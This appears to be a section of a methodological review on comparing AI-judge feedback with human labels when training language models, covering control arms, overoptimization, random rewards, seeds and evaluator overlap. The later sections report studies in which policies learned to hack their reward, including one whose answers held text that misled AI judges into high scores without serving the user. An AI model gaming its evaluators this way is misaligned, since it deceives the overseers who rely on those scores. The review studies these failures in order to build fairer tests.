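*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), includes the same kind of control with newer models. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family was the judge and also wrote the answers for an SFT arm. All arms used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models.

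The judge gave feedback in several ways. In the simplest, it scored a whole answer from 0 to 100. In another, it wrote a checklist for the prompt and then scored each item, with help from programs for the items they could check. The policy then trained with DPO on pairs of its own answers. Three of the benchmarks below test whether answers follow detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard measures the win rate against GPT-4 on difficult user requests.

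| Policy | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Imitation of the judge | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 |
| Plain AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Checklist feedback | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Imitating the judge lowered all four scores, so learning from the larger model's answers can't explain the gain from checklists. The programs don't fully explain it either, because checklist feedback without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. The plain judge brought no gain on these benchmarks, so the benefit depended on how the team used the judge.

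Imitation probably did badly here because the policy was already well trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar case. Its policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after SFT, improved through imitation only when the answers came from a stronger model. But DPO raised the policy's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 using pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. This gain was larger than the one from imitating a 72-billion-parameter model. The researchers note that the policy had already learned from people and GPT-4o, which may have left it less to gain from further imitation.

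The paper attributes the DPO result to the difference between the answers in a pair. In a small experiment, it started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1. Preference training can therefore push a policy far beyond any answer in its data, whether or not the change is an improvement.

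*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the same contrast in the training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. DPO on pairs with the same answers as the preferred responses and a tiny model's answers as the rejected ones raised the average to 72.9. The developers suspect the model had already learned from better answers than Qwen3 32B's.

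In both the *Olmo 3* pairs and those of Geng and colleagues, the larger model's answer always counted as the better one, so labeling by this size rule required no judge. When Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label their pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. A gain from "AI feedback" may therefore come largely from pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's. A team can test for this by training another arm on the same pairs, labeled only by which model wrote each answer.

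### Training on the policy's own answers

The DPO experiments used fixed sets of pairs. In on-policy training, the policy generates new answers as it improves, so it may produce better answers than any in its first samples. This could remove the limitation in the bandit illustration.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) compared on-policy training with imitation using the same 5,000 prompts and reference answers. One arm imitated the reference answers. The other used GRPO with BLEU as the reward, which measures how many short sequences of words an answer shares with the reference. The table shows averages over four benchmarks graded by an AI judge.

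| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 |

Both arms had the same reference answers, so neither had a stronger source than the other. GRPO still did better on the two Qwen models and slightly worse on Llama. Chang and colleagues caution that the two methods optimize so differently that a completely fair comparison is hard. GRPO also had the policy write eight answers for each prompt, which takes much more computation than imitating one.

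Reinforcement learning can also help when no stronger model is involved. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with verifiable rewards to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. When both methods trained on the same prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on new problems, 10.9 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of prompts for which both methods sampled the same number of answers.

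In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an AI judge's live scores also improved a policy for helpful dialogue. The judge was the model the policy started from, so a more capable judge can't account for the gain. The conclusion that Sharma and colleagues drew from ShareGPT and DPO therefore doesn't hold for AI feedback in general. However, none of these later experiments repeats that study's full test with on-policy training, which would train two policies from the same pretrained model, one on a strong judge's live scores and the other to imitate that judge's answers.

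### An SFT arm that imitates the judge

To find out whether a gain comes from the judge's feedback or only from access to a stronger model, a team needs an SFT arm trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts. If the feedback arm does better, it gained more than the policy could have learned by imitating the judge. If the two arms tie, the judge's labels may still be useful, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to the judge's answers.

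The answers should replace the weak demonstrations, as in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. Adding them after the policy's SFT instead tests whether more imitation helps a model that has already learned from good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues and *Olmo 3* show that such imitation can harm the model, which would make almost any feedback look good by comparison. A team that wants to improve a finished model can still include this arm, but should also report the starting model's score.

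An SFT arm controls for the judge's greater capability only if it is trained on answers the judge wrote. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions, compared with 41.8% for an SFT policy trained on question-and-answer pairs derived from a dataset. Unless the judge wrote those answers, part of the 30-point lead could be a gain that imitating the judge would also have produced. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several reward sources, including GPT-4o and two reward models, and reports one SFT arm trained on a teacher's answers, which can control for the capability of at most one of those judges.

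Some teams avoid the gap by using the same large model to write the demonstrations and to judge answers during training. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) does this for a system that interprets searches for games on Roblox, and uses a different generation of that model, from the same provider, to grade the final test. A gain from reinforcement learning then can't be explained by the judge being more capable than the model that wrote the demonstrations. The imitation arm is still needed, because the gain could come from further training on the judge's preferences, and training on more of the judge model's own answers would have had the same effect.

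## Differences in the training step

Two arms of an experiment can use the same prompts, the same number of labels and equally capable labelers, and still train their policies under different conditions. The team decides how to turn the labels into a reward, how long to train, which checkpoint to keep and how many settings to try, and any of these choices can favor one reward source.

### How judgments become rewards

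An arm with human labels usually has a frozen reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes. An AI judge that scores outputs during training avoids this problem, but the policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a live judge three times its size. The policy learned to fool the judge even though the judge had the right answers, and the policy's true reward collapsed.

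Ackermann and colleagues add that some recent teams have dropped the KL penalty when training with verifiers, and warn that dropping it with reward models or AI judges risks reward hacking. If an experiment follows this practice, the penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model in the human arm but not in the verifier arm.

Verifiers also tend to give binary rewards, while judges and reward models give graded ones. With $G$ answers in a group, GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

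$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, as this example with four answers shows:

| Source | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| AI judge | 7.0, 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Verifier | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

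In a verifier arm, the policy learns nothing from a prompt when its answers are all right or all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be right 43% of the time. A judge that scores the same answers from 0 to 10 will nearly always score some of them differently, and even a tiny difference moves the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong. After the same number of steps, the policy trained with the judge has therefore learned from more prompts, although some of the score differences may be meaningless.

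Some versions of GRPO don't divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the effect of a given KL penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

A verifier can give graded rewards too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long arithmetic problems with decimal answers. The models almost never earned a binary reward, which made training unstable, so the researchers gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. If the right answer is 20, an answer of 20.4 earns 0.79 instead of 0. As with the judge's probabilities in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a team could test whether the finer scale matters by adding an arm that rounds the judge's scores to 0 or 1.

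### Proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens as training continues. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

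The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of $n$ answers and the policy is not trained. The second is for reinforcement learning with PPO. $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty. With a larger $\alpha$, the gold reward rises faster at the start, and with a larger $\beta$, it peaks earlier and lower. In reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew larger, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. More labels also gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels learned almost nothing.

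Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard, but that a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), no one has found an equally simple formula for the number of labels, and the paper aims to develop one.

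These results explain why arms trained for the same number of steps may not be equally optimized. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If one arm's reward moves the policy twice as fast, its $d$ is twice as large after the same number of steps.

Suppose two sources follow the formula for reinforcement learning, with invented constants. Source A has $\alpha=1.0$ and $\beta=0.4$, and source B has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.25$.

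| KL divergence | Gold reward, source A | Gold reward, source B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 25 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.24 |

At equal KL divergence, source A leads until the divergence reaches about 14, and source B leads after that. Suppose that after 100 steps A's policy has reached a KL divergence of 16 and B's has reached 4. A then leads by 1.78 to 1.25. After 200 steps the KL divergences are 64 and 16, and B leads by 1.81 to 1.35. A team that trains both arms for the same number of steps could therefore report either source as the winner, depending on when it stops.

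To account for differences in training speed, the team can evaluate several checkpoints from each arm and plot their scores against KL divergence. Comparing the arms at equal KL divergence removes the difference in speed, but the team needs the whole curves to see whether they cross. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold reward. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without making the answers better or worse.

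Giving both arms the same KL penalty does not equalize them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

For the as-used question, each arm can stop at its own best point, as long as the team uses the same rule to find it. In the example, source B would score higher, at 2.26 to 1.79. But finding that point requires a gold standard, because the proxy reward is still rising when the policy starts to get worse. If people choose the checkpoint in the AI arm, that arm has received some human feedback.

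*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) shows how the rule for choosing checkpoints can change which agent ranks first. In it, AI agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per agent. At the final checkpoints, models trained by Codex beat those trained by Claude Code on science, by 31.6 to 30.1, and on medicine, by 42.1 to 40.8. Choosing checkpoints by a proxy score instead raised the scores of Claude Code's models to 33.3 and 43.7, which put them ahead on both subjects, and left Codex's scores unchanged. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but a team with one run per agent could easily have mistaken them for a real effect.

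Trying more settings also gives an arm more chances to score high by luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 3 points higher than an arm that tried one setting. The team should try the same number of settings in each arm, choose between them on separate prompts, and then train the chosen setting again with new random seeds.

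Another way to make the test fair is to tune the existing method more than the new one. *ODIN* (2024), which introduces a reward model designed to ignore length, searched over more settings for the ordinary reward model than for its own. The new model still did better, so extra tuning can't explain its lead.

### Gains from random rewards

With some models, scores rise even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, varying only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows how much each reward added.

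| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with its result in a box | 13.8 |

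The gains from each reward depended on the model family and the benchmark. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained at least 13 points from every reward. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points from rewards for correct answers and no more than 0.4 from any other reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most 7.4 points, and only from informative rewards. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from rewards for correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

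Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Code use can't explain the whole gain, since training on incorrect labels still improved MATH-500 scores when answers with code received no reward.

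Random rewards favor no answer on average, so something else must have strengthened the habit. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability before it samples new answers. With a 20% limit, the bounds for a token that starts at 50% are 40% and 60%. Above 60%, rewards no longer push the probability up, but penalties still push it down. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts at 85%, so its upper bound would be 102%. No probability can reach that, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become likelier, including those that begin a piece of code.

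### Later explanations

The low starting score may account for part of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the starting models than official or standardized evaluations had. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those evaluations. They compared published scores without retesting the models, and some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples.

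*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) raised the untrained model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% by putting one worked example in the prompt. Much of the gain from any reward could therefore come from learning to answer in a suitable format.

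Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also memorized the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, both models' completion rates were zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards brought steady improvement. This experiment removed the memorized problems but also changed the kind of mathematics, so it does not completely separate the two explanations.

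Evidence from inside the model also suggests memorization. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards became more confident of the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text of the problems. Copying activity from some of the trained model's middle layers into the original model recovered many of the answers that training had corrected. Llama showed neither pattern. But on LiveMathBench, the Qwen model improved slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and better use of existing abilities.

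*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. In repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often helped more without it. Random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model, previously trained on a stronger model's answers, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training without clipping became unstable. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards do less damage. This doesn't explain why a strong model would improve, only why it might lose less. Contamination also remains a possible explanation, since they report signs of it in both the original Llama model and the stronger model.

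The choice of algorithm also affects the outcome. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another under GRPO, but had no effect under two algorithms that follow the average reward more faithfully. Small differences between starting models can also change the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers and random rewards and got different results, although the earlier version had already been trained on 3.9 trillion tokens and the later one on only 5 billion more. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks but not on others.

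Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a large gain on one model and an old benchmark does not show that the reward was informative.

### A control arm with an uninformative reward

A team can measure this effect directly by adding an arm whose reward contains no information about the quality of the answers. The arm should have the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the others. The simplest way to make its reward comparable is to shuffle the real rewards within each group of answers, which keeps their scale and spread but breaks the connection with quality. For DPO, the team can pick the preferred answer in each pair at random.

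In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, majority-vote rewards produced 93% of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. Random rewards alone produced a gain of 21.4 points. Majority-vote rewards added 5.7 points to that and rewards for correct answers added 7.7, so the share falls to 74% when the gain from random rewards is subtracted. The subtraction is only approximate, because informative and random rewards can change a policy in different ways. For example, code use rose at first but later declined when correct answers were rewarded.

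A control arm trained on shuffled rewards shows whether a tie between two informative arms is evidence that their reward sources are about equally good. It does not change the difference between those arms, since its gain is subtracted from both. If human labels and an AI judge each add 25 points and shuffled rewards add 24, the experiment can barely detect information in the labels, and the tie is little evidence about which source is better. If shuffled rewards add nothing, the tie is much stronger evidence that the sources are about equally good. The control arm needs several runs, because random rewards can help in one run and hurt in another.

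### Answer length

Training often changes how long answers are. In *Olmo 3*, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning before leveling off. If evaluators like long answers, the arm whose reward encourages length has an advantage. The adjustment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is one way to remove it. A common version uses this model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{1-P(\text{A wins})}=\theta+\gamma\,(L_A-L_B)$$

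Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the evaluator's choice, and $\theta$ gives the result for answers of equal length. Suppose policy A wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are always 50 words longer, and $\gamma$ is 0.008 per word. Length then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.405 on the left side, so the adjusted win rate is 50%.

This adjustment assumes that length itself does not make an answer better. If policy A's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the adjustment removes a real improvement. It also assumes that an extra word has the same effect for both policies and at any length. When one policy's answers are always longer, as in the example, no two compared answers have the same length, so the adjusted result is an extrapolation.

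A team can instead control for length during training, for example by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. *ODIN* tested this penalty against its own method, a reward model with two outputs. One output learns to track length, the other learns to be independent of it, and only the second provides the reward. *ODIN* compared the best scores that each method's policies reached at each average length. The penalty improved these scores, but the two-output model improved them more. Controlling length does not necessarily prevent other reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but the policies still over-optimized.

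Answer length can also differ greatly when accuracy does not. *QLPO* (2026) compared GRPO with a method designed to shorten answers. On one 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 68.7% accuracy and 9,256 tokens per answer, while the other method averaged 69.0% and 6,753 tokens. The two methods would be nearly tied on an accuracy test, but an evaluator who reads the answers might prefer one of them. A team should therefore report length alongside the raw and adjusted results.

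### Random seeds

Training the same policy twice on the same labels can give different scores. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, affects the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a screen, the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts the policy trained on. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much scores can vary when the reward stays the same.

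The usual error bars cover only sampling variation in the evaluation and omit variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the training variance was about twice the sampling variance. If the two are independent, the total variance is about three times the sampling variance, so the usual error bars are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

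The standard deviation between runs differs widely across recent studies. It was 0.4 to 0.7 points in *QLPO* and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which both averaged scores over several mathematics benchmarks. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, which reports each domain separately, it was mostly 1 to 3 points but reached 6.9 for code.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how results from a single seed can be misleading. It compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

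| Seed | Cue-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts | GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

Cue-GRPO wins all three comparisons with 256 attempts. With one attempt, it wins only with seed 42, the seed used in the main experiment.

If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ and each arm has $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. If $s$ is 2 points, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run per arm, 1.6 with three and 1.0 with eight. A team with one run per arm could therefore see a 3-point difference between two equally good reward sources. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces $s$, so the experiment may need fewer runs.

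Using the same seeds in both arms can also reduce noise in the measured difference between them. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a variant of GRPO beat the original by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three shared seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the runs were unrelated, the two methods' separate variation would give a standard deviation of 0.8. The benefit may be smaller for arms with different reward sources, because their policies soon generate different answers.

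Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the variation in training. If every run uses the same human labels, agreement between runs does not show whether another group of labelers would lead to the same result. To measure that, researchers can divide the labelers into groups and train a separate policy on each group's labels. Similarly, they can repeat the AI-judge arm with a different judge or prompt.

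## Grading a policy with the kind of judge that trained it

If the AI judge that supplied the rewards also grades the finished policies, a policy trained on those rewards can learn to give answers that the judge overrates and score well because of them. A policy trained on human rewards has no such advantage when the same judge grades it. Repeating the training run with new seeds does not reveal this error, because every run can learn to give overrated answers.

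The training judge and the evaluator can overlap in four ways:

- They can be the same model, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues.
- They can belong to the same family, like GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of a model that OpenAI released with downloadable weights.
- They can share a source of training data. For example, one may have learned to judge by imitating the other.
- They can share blind spots even if different developers trained them on different data. For example, both may accept a reference to a book without checking that the book exists.

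### How a shared bias raises the score

Let $q(y)$ be the quality of an answer $y$, and let $b_E(y)$ be the evaluator's bias, the amount by which it consistently overrates that answer. The measured score is then quality plus bias:

$$s_E(y)=q(y)+b_E(y)$$

The training judge has its own bias, $b_T$, and gives the reward $q(y)+b_T(y)$. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ makes highly rewarded answers more common. As long as the policy changes only modestly, the average of any property of its answers rises by about the covariance between that property and the reward, divided by $\beta$. If neither bias is related to quality, the increases are:

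$$\Delta\,\text{quality}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\beta},\qquad \Delta\,\text{score}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Cov}(b_T,b_E)}{\beta}$$

The variances and the covariance are taken over the starting policy's answers to a prompt. When the judge and the evaluator tend to overrate the same answers, the covariance of their biases is positive, which raises the score without raising the quality. Errors that change at random with each grading don't have this effect.

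Suppose that the variance of quality, the variance of each bias and $\beta$ all equal 1.

| Evaluator | Correlation of biases | Rise in quality | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training judge itself | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A related judge | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| An unrelated judge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a human arm whose labelers have biases of the same size, but unrelated to the evaluator's, quality and score would both rise by 1. If the related judge evaluates both arms, the AI arm appears to have gained 50% more than the human arm, although the two policies are equally good. If the starting policy's answers to each prompt were all of the same quality, training could not improve them, but the related judge's score would still rise by 0.5.

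The same reasoning applies to people who both label the training pairs and evaluate the policies, as the crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm may have done. Some of their biases are particular to that group, and others are common to most people. Suppose their biases have a total variance of 1, of which the common part accounts for 0.4. The human arm's score then rises by 1 more than its quality does if the labelers also evaluate the policies, and by 0.4 more if new people do. New evaluators remove the effect of the labelers' particular tastes, but not the effect of habits most people share, such as trusting a confident answer without checking it. Whether a shared preference counts as bias depends on the policy's purpose, as with errors in labels.

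### A gold standard that the policy learned to fool

The formula covers answers that the starting policy already writes, but with longer training the policy can also learn to write new kinds of answer that judges overrate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues, in which an AI model replaces people as the gold standard.

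The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons at length before giving an answer a score from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its judgments to train smaller judges, all based on Qwen3 models. Some learned to output the score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed badly formatted output.

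Each judge provided the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to another 1,000 prompts.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely hacking the reward. Most of them reached the maximum reward of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

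The reasoning judges had succeeded by the experiment's own standard. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that the answers contained text that misled AI judges into giving them high scores, and did not do what the user had asked. GPT-OSS-120B still rated the answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this kind of answer.

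The policy also did well on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the starting model mattered too.

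GPT-4.1 had no role in the training. It also compared pairs of answers, whereas the gold judge scored single answers, and it saw different prompts. Even so, a team that used it as an outside check would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better than some of the strongest models of 2025, so a different judge is not always independent. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this result does not show how well such answers would do with another developer's judge.

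Measuring how well the training judges agreed with the gold judge would not have given a warning. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a list of criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Low |
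| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Only the judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But these judges may also have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. The small judges and the gold judge came from different developers, so avoiding judges from the same family would not have removed any shared weaknesses.

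### Checking two training judges against a panel

A team can also check the training judge against a panel of evaluators instead of a single one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

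The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in one arm and GPT-OSS-120B in the other, with identical training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched it on 92% of each.

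Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to accept since the previous check. The table shows the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

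The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. In medicine, the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected rose by a similar amount when the researchers used policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

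The panel was not fully independent of the training judges, because GPT-5.4, one of its members, and both training judges come from OpenAI. The measure counts a mistake only when all three panel members reject a criterion that the training judge accepted, so it leaves out any mistake that GPT-5.4 also makes. The rates in the table could therefore be too low. The difference between the arms could also be too large if GPT-5.4 shares more mistakes with GPT-OSS-120B than with GPT-4o-mini.

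GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many rejected acceptances as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of all cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge accepted something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence of a general limit to judging by rubric. A training judge from another developer would have tested this better, because judges from the same developer could share these weaknesses.

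The panel and the training judge also shared the rubrics. AI judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the judges without rubrics found them less accurate, relevant and concise. Most of the gains were on criteria that required only the presence of some piece of content, so a long answer could meet them despite these faults. Changing the evaluator does not correct a flaw in the criteria if the new evaluator uses the same criteria.

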